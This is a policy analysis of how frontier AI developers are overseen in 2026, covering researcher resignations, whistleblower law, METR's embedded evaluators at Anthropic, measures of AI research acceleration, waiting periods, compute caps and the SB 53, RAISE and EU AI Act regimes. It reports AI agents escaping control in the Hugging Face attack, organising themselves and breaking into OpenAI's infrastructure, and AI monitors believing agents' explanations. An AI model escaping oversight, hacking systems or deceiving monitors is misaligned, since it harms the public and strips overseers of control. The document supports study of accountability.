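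Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier to join METR. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition makes every frontier developer spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck. Benton's main complaint is that outsiders can't see what is happening. A company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing, so Benton wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, report near-misses, and let independent assessors check their safety frameworks against minimum standards.

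Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for METR at about the same time and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026), Engels sees a "terrifying chance" that AI will cause immense harm within five years, but doesn't claim to know the exact probability. Engels plans to study how misalignment arises in training and whether current remedies are good enough.

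Sceptics focused on Coxon, whose posts reached by far the most people. David Sacks, a White House adviser, objected that Coxon had revealed nothing new. *Follow the Power*, a newsletter by Amuse on X that takes Sacks's side, says that when WIRED asked Coxon whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered, "No, not yet." It also says that The Wall Street Journal published its story 18 minutes before his first post, and that people from AI safety groups were among the first to share it. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thinks Coxon's fear is sincere but describes the publicity as a well-organised campaign (Goertzel 2026, *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*).

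Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he also rejects the word "whistleblower", saying he only said in public what researchers discuss in private. So he and Sacks largely agree that he disclosed no secret. Lambert (2026) explains the attention more simply in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, arguing that the year's incidents and breakthroughs had already made people uneasy and that fear spreads easily.

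Coxon's resignation is useful evidence of what an informed person believed, and he gave up money to say it. The help he got with publicity doesn't weaken his argument. But it is about where the race will lead, and readers can judge it without trusting him. None of the three produced a document showing that managers had ignored a failed test, which would be a different kind of evidence.

Employees can also speak without resigning. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and kept his job at Anthropic. But Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* says current staff often avoid talking about extinction risk because of pressure from colleagues, and sometimes because they lack permission, especially at Anthropic.

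### What protects an employee who speaks

A company can discourage criticism through the contracts people sign when they leave. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees never to criticise it, and had threatened to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, wouldn't sign. Altman apologised, said the company had never taken back anyone's shares, and released former employees from the terms. Anthropic had used similar clauses in some severance agreements and also dropped them that year. In its October 2024 safety policy, Anthropic promised not to use such clauses to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

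Companies still use confidentiality agreements, and they have good reasons to. An engineer who publishes a flaw in a model's safeguards, for example, might help attackers. The law therefore mostly protects people who report problems to the authorities or to someone inside the company.

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the law. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell the employee each month what they are doing about the report. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would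 have taken the same step anyway.

These protections have large gaps. They cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so they would probably have excluded Coxon for nearly all of his career. They don't cover posts on social media, and a general warning about superintelligence may not be specific enough to qualify. METR's researchers inside Anthropic probably aren't covered either, because they aren't Anthropic's employees.

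Anthropic's listing gave its employees another protection. Federal law bars listed companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. Since Anthropic describes its safety work to investors, an employee who knew a description was false might be protected for reporting it. An employee who thought the work was accurately described but inadequate would not be protected.

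### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator can look for problems without waiting for an employee to risk their career by reporting them. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR researchers had received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff may talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of how the models are designed.

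Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers, and METR is so far the only group in the highest.

| Tier | What evaluators can see | Who decides what they publish |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest, including the biosecurity group SecureBio | Enough for a narrow review | Anthropic must approve the findings |
| Middle | More information | The evaluators |
| Highest, only METR so far | Nearly as much as an employee | METR, though Anthropic can remove information in a few categories set in advance |

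If Anthropic removes something, METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. This makes it harder for Anthropic to hide an embarrassing result by claiming it is confidential.

METR had already shown that it would criticise Anthropic. METR (2026) reviewed the part on automated research in the company's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access, which is a good sign because a company that wanted only praise could have looked for another evaluator.

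Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work full-time inside the largest banks. But bank examiners can stay without the bank's consent, and their agency can order the bank to change. METR has neither power, though it can publish its findings, while bank examiners must keep most of theirs confidential. Even legal power isn't always enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors hadn't acted forcefully enough.

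### Evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI has promised a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI gave outsiders much less freedom in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express reports that the three researchers from METR and Redwood Research could read the agents' records only in OpenAI's offices, and only those from the week of the attack. OpenAI first invited them for two days, then asked them back twice, for six days in total.

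Six days wasn't enough time. Ajeya Cotra of METR said the team's view changed "in big ways" over that period, and the team learned how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thinks the investigation may have missed the most important part, because the agents had also broken into much of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI's separate report covered the whole two months in less depth.

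OpenAI supported the publication of METR's 91-page report and said it would use what it had learned to improve future investigations. In October METR published the results of a longer exercise, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. But someone invited to test one system sees less than someone who can walk around the company and ask questions.

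### What evaluators can miss or leave out

The evaluators depend on companies for access. During METR's assessment of four developers in early 2026, a company could leave without the public finding out at any point before it approved the use of its confidential information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed, but readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and left when the results looked bad.

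METR is unusually open about how this affected its work. It objected only to the company redactions that seemed important, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't very relevant to its conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions, but its report was probably less critical than one by an inspector with a legal right to return would have been.

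Hiring creates a similar difficulty. Benton and Engels are valuable to METR because they know how frontier developers work, but they may also have friends on the teams that METR examines. METR can reduce this problem by keeping new staff out of reviews of their former employers, but it then loses some of their knowledge where it would help most.

Six people also can't read every record. If each of them read 100 records a day for 250 working days, they would read 150,000, or about 0.03% of the 481 million that Anthropic searched after its testing incidents. They have to let AI read most of the rest. METR did this at OpenAI, and its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, found the AI "very credulous" because it often believed the agents' own explanations.

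Security specialists disagree about how much this matters. In comments collected by Global Security Mag, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that the company should add evaluators as its models become more capable. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people have been asking for. Both can be right, because six researchers are enough to question a safety argument closely but too few to establish that nothing has gone wrong elsewhere in the company.

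Giving evaluators more access also creates a security risk for the developer. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A company can fairly ask evaluators to work on the company's own computers, as Anthropic does, but the security risk is a poor reason to limit them to six days.

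The table shows the strongest power each group has over a project that managers want to continue.

| Who | Strongest power | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's directors and safety committee | Delay: can halt a release or replace the company's directors | Overlap between the boards; staff may revolt |
| Anthropic's trustees | Delay, indirectly: can replace a majority of the board | Slow; they rely on the company for information |
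| Anthropic's other shareholders | Advise; some can sue | The founders can outvote them |
| Employees acting together | Delay: can refuse to work | Nobody has organised this to stop a project |
| An employee acting alone | Disclose | Confidentiality, lost shares and narrow legal protection |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Disclose, without the company's approval | Six people, no right to stay |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Disclose, about one week of events | Six days on site |
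| Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier | Advise | Anthropic must approve what they publish |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advise | Management makes the decision |

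## Measuring how much a delay slows development

An evaluator inside a company can confirm that the company postponed a project, but postponing a project doesn't always slow development. A company that starts one training run late while its researchers carry on as before may lose very little progress. To check a company's claim that it slowed down, an outsider needs to know how fast the company was improving its models beforehand, what it held back, and how much its other work made up for the loss.

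### How fast Anthropic was moving

METR has made the most detailed public estimate of a frontier developer's speed. It studied Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* a week later. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the report at length, lists the evidence. It included test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used for training, and records of how much more efficient Anthropic's methods had become. METR also saw staff surveys, counts of code written, spending on AI agents and forecasts for a future model, and it interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

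METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence is an index that combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

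According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the extra speed to the use of AI in research, though it considers this estimate very uncertain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (computing power) was not the cause. If Anthropic's speed has doubled, it would be working at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI. A rule that limits the use of AI in research therefore acts on the main source of the extra speed.

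Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work, saying that the best internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. Research needs both people and chips to run experiments, so making researchers more productive speeds up a company's research by a smaller factor. In a July note, a researcher at METR (2026) guessed that overall research would double in speed when researchers became about 3.5 times as productive. If the same relationship (a power law) held for larger gains, a 12-fold gain would make research about four times as fast, or twice what METR found. The note also suggests that some of the extra code is long-winded or barely useful.

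METR may still have overestimated the acceleration, because the index measures tasks whose results are easy to check and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI, a research group, found that three of four public measures show progress speeding up since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A new kind of model can therefore speed up progress even if AI does none of the research. METR's estimate could also be too low if automating more research tasks is already speeding up progress in ways the index doesn't capture. According to Zvi, METR's staff hadn't expected a large acceleration, so the result probably doesn't just reflect their expectations.

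Someone with access only to public models could have missed most of this acceleration. Zvi points out that those models' scores also fit a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Anthropic's report on Haiku 5.5, a public model, put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because METR included newer, unreleased models. A test of whether Anthropic has slowed down has to include unreleased models too.

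### What Anthropic removed from the report

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say where they depended on missing material. METR admits that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than METR would like.

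Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially valuable and "risk handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which is essentially the danger METR was warning about. The second reason is better than the first, since a published method for faster research would speed up the whole field. But the redactions leave some important claims with little public support. For example, METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its view of the possible obstacles several times, and Anthropic removed the analysis.

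Anthropic's earlier public risk report, from August, was less alarming. According to Benzinga (2026), it put the acceleration below a factor of 2, though the company was less sure of this than before because its most concrete tests had stopped registering improvements. METR read both the public and private versions and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An outsider who had used the August report as a baseline would have set the old speed too low, so a later slowdown would have looked smaller than it was, or even like an acceleration.

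### What the six-week delay changes

On November 30, less than four weeks after METR's report, Anthropic announced its six-week delay to pretraining. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, so the company would lose only about 5% to 7% of the 42 days. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

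The effect is so small because research continues during the delay. A training run delayed from November to January can use any better methods researchers find in the meantime, so it should produce a stronger model than it would have in November. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) calls this build-up of unused improvements an algorithmic overhang, and gives it as a reason not to make developers delay training itself.

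Amodei and Lifland can both be right because they are measuring different things. Anthropic could release its next model six weeks late and lose much of its lead, with almost no change in when its models become dangerous.

Lifland's figure also leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is replacing outside software with its own, improving the data and tasks it trains models on, and checking whether major new methods make models harder to monitor before it adopts them. If this work prevents a serious failure, the delay will be worth much more than three days. Outsiders would need evidence about the work itself to judge whether it does.

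No outsider could find a delay of two or three days in test scores. Even a complete stop would be hard to see. Suppose Anthropic normally worked at twice its old speed and halted all research for six weeks of the year. Its average speed for the year would be

2 × 46/52 ≈ 1.77.

METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide for its method to reliably distinguish a year with a six-week halt from a year without one.

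A forecast made before the delay would be a better basis for comparison. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, which suggests that an evaluator could keep a copy of such a forecast and the training schedule, then compare them with what the company did. If the model was late or weaker than expected, the evaluator would still have to rule out other causes, such as a failed experiment or a late delivery of chips.

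Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date for the current delay, and the October prospectus doesn't show whether that date was realistic. To outsiders, a company that set an ambitious date, missed it for ordinary reasons and called the difference a safety delay would look the same as one that slowed down for safety.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei described its delays in launching models, both internally and publicly, as costly. A pause on public release can prevent misuse, but it doesn't slow research if staff can keep using the new models. For this reason, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* doesn't count release delays as pacing.

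### Why a waiting period costs less than its length

Anthropic's waiting period limits internal use by keeping each new model out of capabilities research for 14 days. Staff can keep using the previous model during that time, so the company loses only the extra speed the new one would have given it.

Suppose research runs at 1.8 times the baseline speed with the old model and 2.0 times with the new one. In a 60-day wait, the company makes 60 × 1.8 = 108 baseline days of progress instead of 60 × 2.0 = 120. It loses 12 baseline days, which it can make up in 6 calendar days at the new speed. The general rule is

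calendar days lost = length of the wait × (1 − old speed ÷ new speed).

In the same case, a 14-day wait would set development back by 1.4 days. The setback is nearly as long as the wait only when the new model is so much better that work done with the old one hardly matters.

The losses add up over several models, because each model arrives later and then has to wait as well. The losses also grow if each new model speeds up research by more than the last. The table shows four models that each wait 60 days, with speeds chosen for illustration.

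| Speed with the old model | Speed with the new model | Baseline days lost | Calendar days lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 2.0 | 12 | 6 |
| 2.0 | 2.5 | 30 | 12 |
| 2.5 | 4.0 | 90 | 22.5 |
| 4.0 | 8.0 | 240 | 30 |
| | | **Total** | **70.5** |

After four models, the company is about ten weeks behind where it would have been. If every model had brought only the small improvement in the top row, the company would have taken ten models to fall 60 days behind.

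The table assumes that each wait ends before the next model is ready, but Anthropic may already be training models too quickly for that. The Indian Express reports that the three unreleased models in METR's study finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. Under a 90-day wait, staff could not have used the July model for capabilities research until October, when its two successors were still waiting. They would have been working with a model two generations old, and the loss would have been larger than the formula gives for one step.

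### What the forecasts say about longer waits

The AI Futures Project measures delay by two milestones. The earlier is when AI matches the best human AI researchers and can fully automate their work, and the later is when AI can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
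| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These results fit the simple calculation fairly well. By the earlier milestone the delay is about as long as the wait, and by the later one it is nearly twice as long, as one would expect when small losses accumulate over many models.

All the figures are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes. For the 60-to-90-day wait, the forecasters assumed that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. Lifland calls that assumption generous. The 14-day estimate likewise assumes that Anthropic keeps the rule throughout the time AI is taking over research. The company could end its experiment before most of the delay occurs, since the last two models in the table of four account for more than two-thirds of it.

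Gould and Bostock estimate that waiting periods would cause delays of 37 and 126 days. They measure the delay to a different milestone than Lifland does, so comparing their figures with his doesn't show which forecast is more optimistic. The same waiting period causes a longer delay when measured at a later milestone, so a claim that a rule delays development by four months means little without a stated milestone.

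Both sets of numbers come from models of a process that nobody has observed from start to finish. METR's study covers only one input, how much AI speeds up research now, and the plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasts are useful for comparing policies, because an error in the assumed speed of progress would affect the results for all of them. They are much weaker evidence of how many weeks a particular policy would delay development. In the forecasts, a 14-day wait kept up for years slows development far more than postponing one training run.

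### Designing a waiting period that a company can't dodge

A waiting period is easy to explain and doesn't require anyone to agree on how dangerous a model is. It also guarantees some time for testing before a new model starts to influence its successors. Its effect depends on the details, many of which annawang has worked out.

In that proposal, a developer sends an auditor a hash of each model version it wants to use. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the model's exact weights, so the auditor doesn't need a copy of the model to confirm later which version the developer filed. Staff may use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days has passed. The wait would start at 10 days and could rise to 90, because some faults appear only in long tasks or when many agents work together.

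A developer could try to avoid the wait by improving its model in steps too small for any version to count as a new model. The proposal therefore compares every version with the last model that completed its wait, so ten small improvements would trigger the rule just as one large improvement would. A developer pays a penalty if it says a model isn't covered and later finds that it is. In an emergency, the auditor can let the developer use one named version early to deal with a specific incident.

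The exemptions are harder to police. Anthropic lets staff use a new model for alignment and security work during the wait, while annawang would allow only safety testing. Anthropic's version has an advantage, because the best model may also be the best at finding flaws. But much research advances both alignment and capabilities. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better researcher, and a team under pressure could describe such work as alignment.

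A hash also proves only that a model existed by a certain date. It doesn't show whether staff used the model before filing it or ignored the rule afterwards. To check that, an auditor would need records of who ran which model and for what, and would have to be sure the records were complete.

Lifland would like a much longer wait than 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project has suggested allowing only models trained at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. With a wait that long, the models a company uses for AI research could be several generations behind its best one, and the company would have a much stronger reason to cheat.

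### Limiting the chips used for research

The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Such a cap would limit both the experiments people can run and the number of AI agents that can help them, since agents need chips too. It would apply continuously, so a company couldn't get around it by changing when it calls a model finished.

Caps on computing power have to be strict to slow progress much. ChinaTalk points out that each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If a step takes ten times as much, a company that loses half its chips falls behind by only about 0.3 of a step (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3), and it would have to lose 90% to fall a whole step behind. ChinaTalk uses this argument to reassure Americans that they could give up computing power without losing their lead, but it also implies that a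 modest cap would not delay development by much.

A company can also get more out of the chips it is allowed. METR found that Anthropic roughly doubled its speed without faster growth in training compute, so a cap that held that growth steady might not have prevented any of the acceleration. Regulators would probably have to tighten the limit as methods improved.

The other weak point is the definition of research. The same chips can run experiments and serve customers, and a company could describe an experiment as product development or rent extra capacity through a partner. Caps have an advantage over other methods because outsiders can measure buildings, chips and electricity more easily than ideas. But finding out what the chips are doing requires access to the company's systems. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, calls for the US to speed up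 work on verification technology that would let parties who distrust each other check an agreement.

### Making the next step depend on safety evidence

Amodei wants to block the training or use of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. This approach is the best targeted of the three. It doesn't delay a company while its models are safe, and it gives a company that wants to move faster a reason to spend more on safety. A waiting period doesn't give companies that reason, because it ends on the same day whether or not anyone has used it well.

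Fist and colleagues propose a milder version. The government would specify the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Companies that passed that point would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues aren't sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks, partly because a government might regulate badly.

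It is hard to decide what counts as enough evidence. A threshold could delay a model for years or not at all, depending on who judges the safety case and how demanding they are. Companies can influence the outcome by choosing the tests, wording the threshold or arguing that a bad result doesn't matter. Anthropic redefined its own threshold for AI research more than once in 2026. Tests also stop being useful once models reach the top of the scale, as Anthropic found with its own models.

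Lifland disagrees with Amodei about relying on thresholds now, and thinks disputed judgment calls are unavoidable while the science of assessing risk is so immature. The AI Futures Project still thinks the government should be able to block a model, because it trusts companies even less than the government to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

This kind of pacing would be the hardest for outsiders to verify. They can check a date or count chips without understanding how a model works, but to check a safety case they need the evidence behind it and the skill to judge that evidence. In METR's study, skilled people saw the evidence, but the public mostly didn't. An evaluator with the same access could still test Anthropic's 14-day wait today. The evaluator would note when the next model finishes training and search two weeks of usage records for capabilities work, including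 any that staff have labelled as safety.

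## What laws can require and enforce

Anthropic can end its 14-day waiting period at any time, and only a law could prevent that. Governments can make a developer disclose what it is doing, submit its models to outside tests, pay for the harm it causes, or stop training or selling a model. Existing laws mostly require disclosure, although the European Union can also inspect a model and restrict its sale.

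The table summarizes the three main laws as of December 2026. Its sources are the text of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
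| Who it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | All providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most advanced |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |
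| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| Enforcement so far | No known penalty | None yet | Formal requests for information |

### Disclosure in California and New York

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. If it makes an important change, it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. When it releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks from internal deployment.

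California's SB 53 doesn't set a minimum standard for a company's framework or require developers to get permission to train or release a model. The threat of a fine also encourages companies to promise little in their frameworks. Zvi complains that Anthropic has already written one document for SB 53 and another "for real", meaning its Responsible Scaling Policy.

SB 53 partly addresses this problem by banning materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. The ban also covers statements outside the legal document, so a company that falsely claimed to be following its voluntary policy could break the law. But the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and the company remains free to drop the voluntary promise.

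The law also defines an incident narrowly. Developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

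Nobody died in the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the clause on deception applied, and lawyers could dispute whether it did. In an article carried by The Indian Express, Representative Suhas Subramanyam said he couldn't be sure whether the attack was unprecedented, because reporting such incidents was still voluntary.

The California legislature weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, counted some kinds of incident only if they cause actual harm, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also made the risk assessments for internal models confidential. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

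New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes similar duties but sets a stricter reporting deadline. Developers have 72 hours from when they have enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, even if they haven't finished investigating it. California gives them 15 days from when they discover the incident. Neither deadline would have helped much with the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI took eight weeks to understand what its agents were doing.

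New York has also set up an office to oversee developers and a portal where the large ones must register by January 1. A new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced models and help the office review safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

Supporters of these laws defend disclosure as a first step. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) adds that disclosure gives governments the evidence they need to write better rules later. It also says California still has to strengthen outside evaluation, ensure that serious incidents are reported to the state, and prepare for recursive self-improvement.

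That argument depends on officials acting on what they learn, and the public will learn less. California's first annual incident report, due in 2027, will combine and anonymise the data, so readers may not be able to tell which company had the most incidents.

### What the EU can inspect and restrict

The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with large-scale risks, including loss of control, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

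A voluntary code of practice describes how to meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies. When the code appeared in 2025, Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

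Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order changes and issue fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office can also restrict a model's access to the European market. These powers took effect 12 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the attack from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

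The AI Office first used its new powers on August 29. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office sent developers binding questions about security, outside evaluations and monitoring. The office didn't name the developers, but a senior official reportedly confirmed that they included makers of some of the world's most advanced models. If their answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the models itself. It doesn't appear to have fined a frontier developer yet.

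These powers are much stronger than California's, but the Act applies to models that companies put on the European market. It is less clear how far the AI Office could control a research model that never leaves an American company, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### Audits and the White House accord

Illinois goes further than California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act by requiring independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027. California also created a framework for independent AI auditing in September 2026. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety framework, which makes it harder for the company to write one policy and act on another. But a weak safety framework will still pass if the auditor only checks compliance.

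The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

- controls inside the company that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, in training and in use
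- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems

OpenAI and Anthropic already had board safety committees, so the accord's last layer required little change from them. The outside check matters more, but Business Standard points out that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method. A company can therefore choose an undemanding evaluator and still keep its promise.

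The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Amodei signed it, but two months later he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. The accord could still matter in court, because a company that falsely claimed to have all four layers might be violating SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

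### Making developers pay for harm

People and governments can also sue a developer under laws that weren't written for AI. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

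Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and ignored signs that its agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

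Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the total would be only $200,000, though it could be far higher if the court counted misleading statements to individual users. The state is also asking the court to make OpenAI give up profits, monitor its models and test them in secure environments. Such an order would do more to control OpenAI than any fine available under SB 53.

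Liability has an advantage over regulation because nobody has to predict every danger and write a rule for it. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, an October 2025 proposal, would rely heavily on liability. Courts would deal with harm under existing law, developers would disclose their safety methods, and states would hold off on several kinds of AI law for three years.

In passages that Zvi quotes, Amodei argues that a company should pay for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care, and that complying with an AI law shouldn't protect it from being sued. But he rejects the idea that liability is enough by itself, and wants regulation too. Zvi agrees that liability isn't enough, because a developer's incentives don't reflect the danger to everyone else.

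Liability can't make a company bear the full risk of a disaster that does more damage than the company is worth. Suppose an Anthropic model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, which is an expected harm of $100 billion. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, so its own expected loss would be at most $17.5 billion, less than a fifth of the expected harm. A severe enough disaster might also leave no working court to hear the case.

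### Would a fine make a developer wait?

Suppose Anthropic's legal framework required the company to hold back a new model for a month while it finished the safeguards. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. Most customers would keep using the older models, so assume the delay would cost only 5% of a month's revenue, or $280 million. Also assume a 50% chance that officials would discover an early release and impose the maximum fine.

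| Law | Maximum fine | Expected fine | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $0.5 million | $280 million |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | $1.5 million | $280 million |
| EU AI Act, at the current rate of sales | about $2 billion | about $1 billion | $280 million |

Under SB 53, waiting would cost $280 million, 560 times the expected fine. If the delay cost only 1% of a month's revenue, it would still cost 112 times the expected fine. Even if detection were certain, the maximum fine for one violation would be $1 million, far less than the cost of waiting. A much smaller company, with $500 million in annual revenue, has the same incentive. It makes about $42 million a month, and losing 5% of that would cost it $2.1 million, more than twice the maximum fine.

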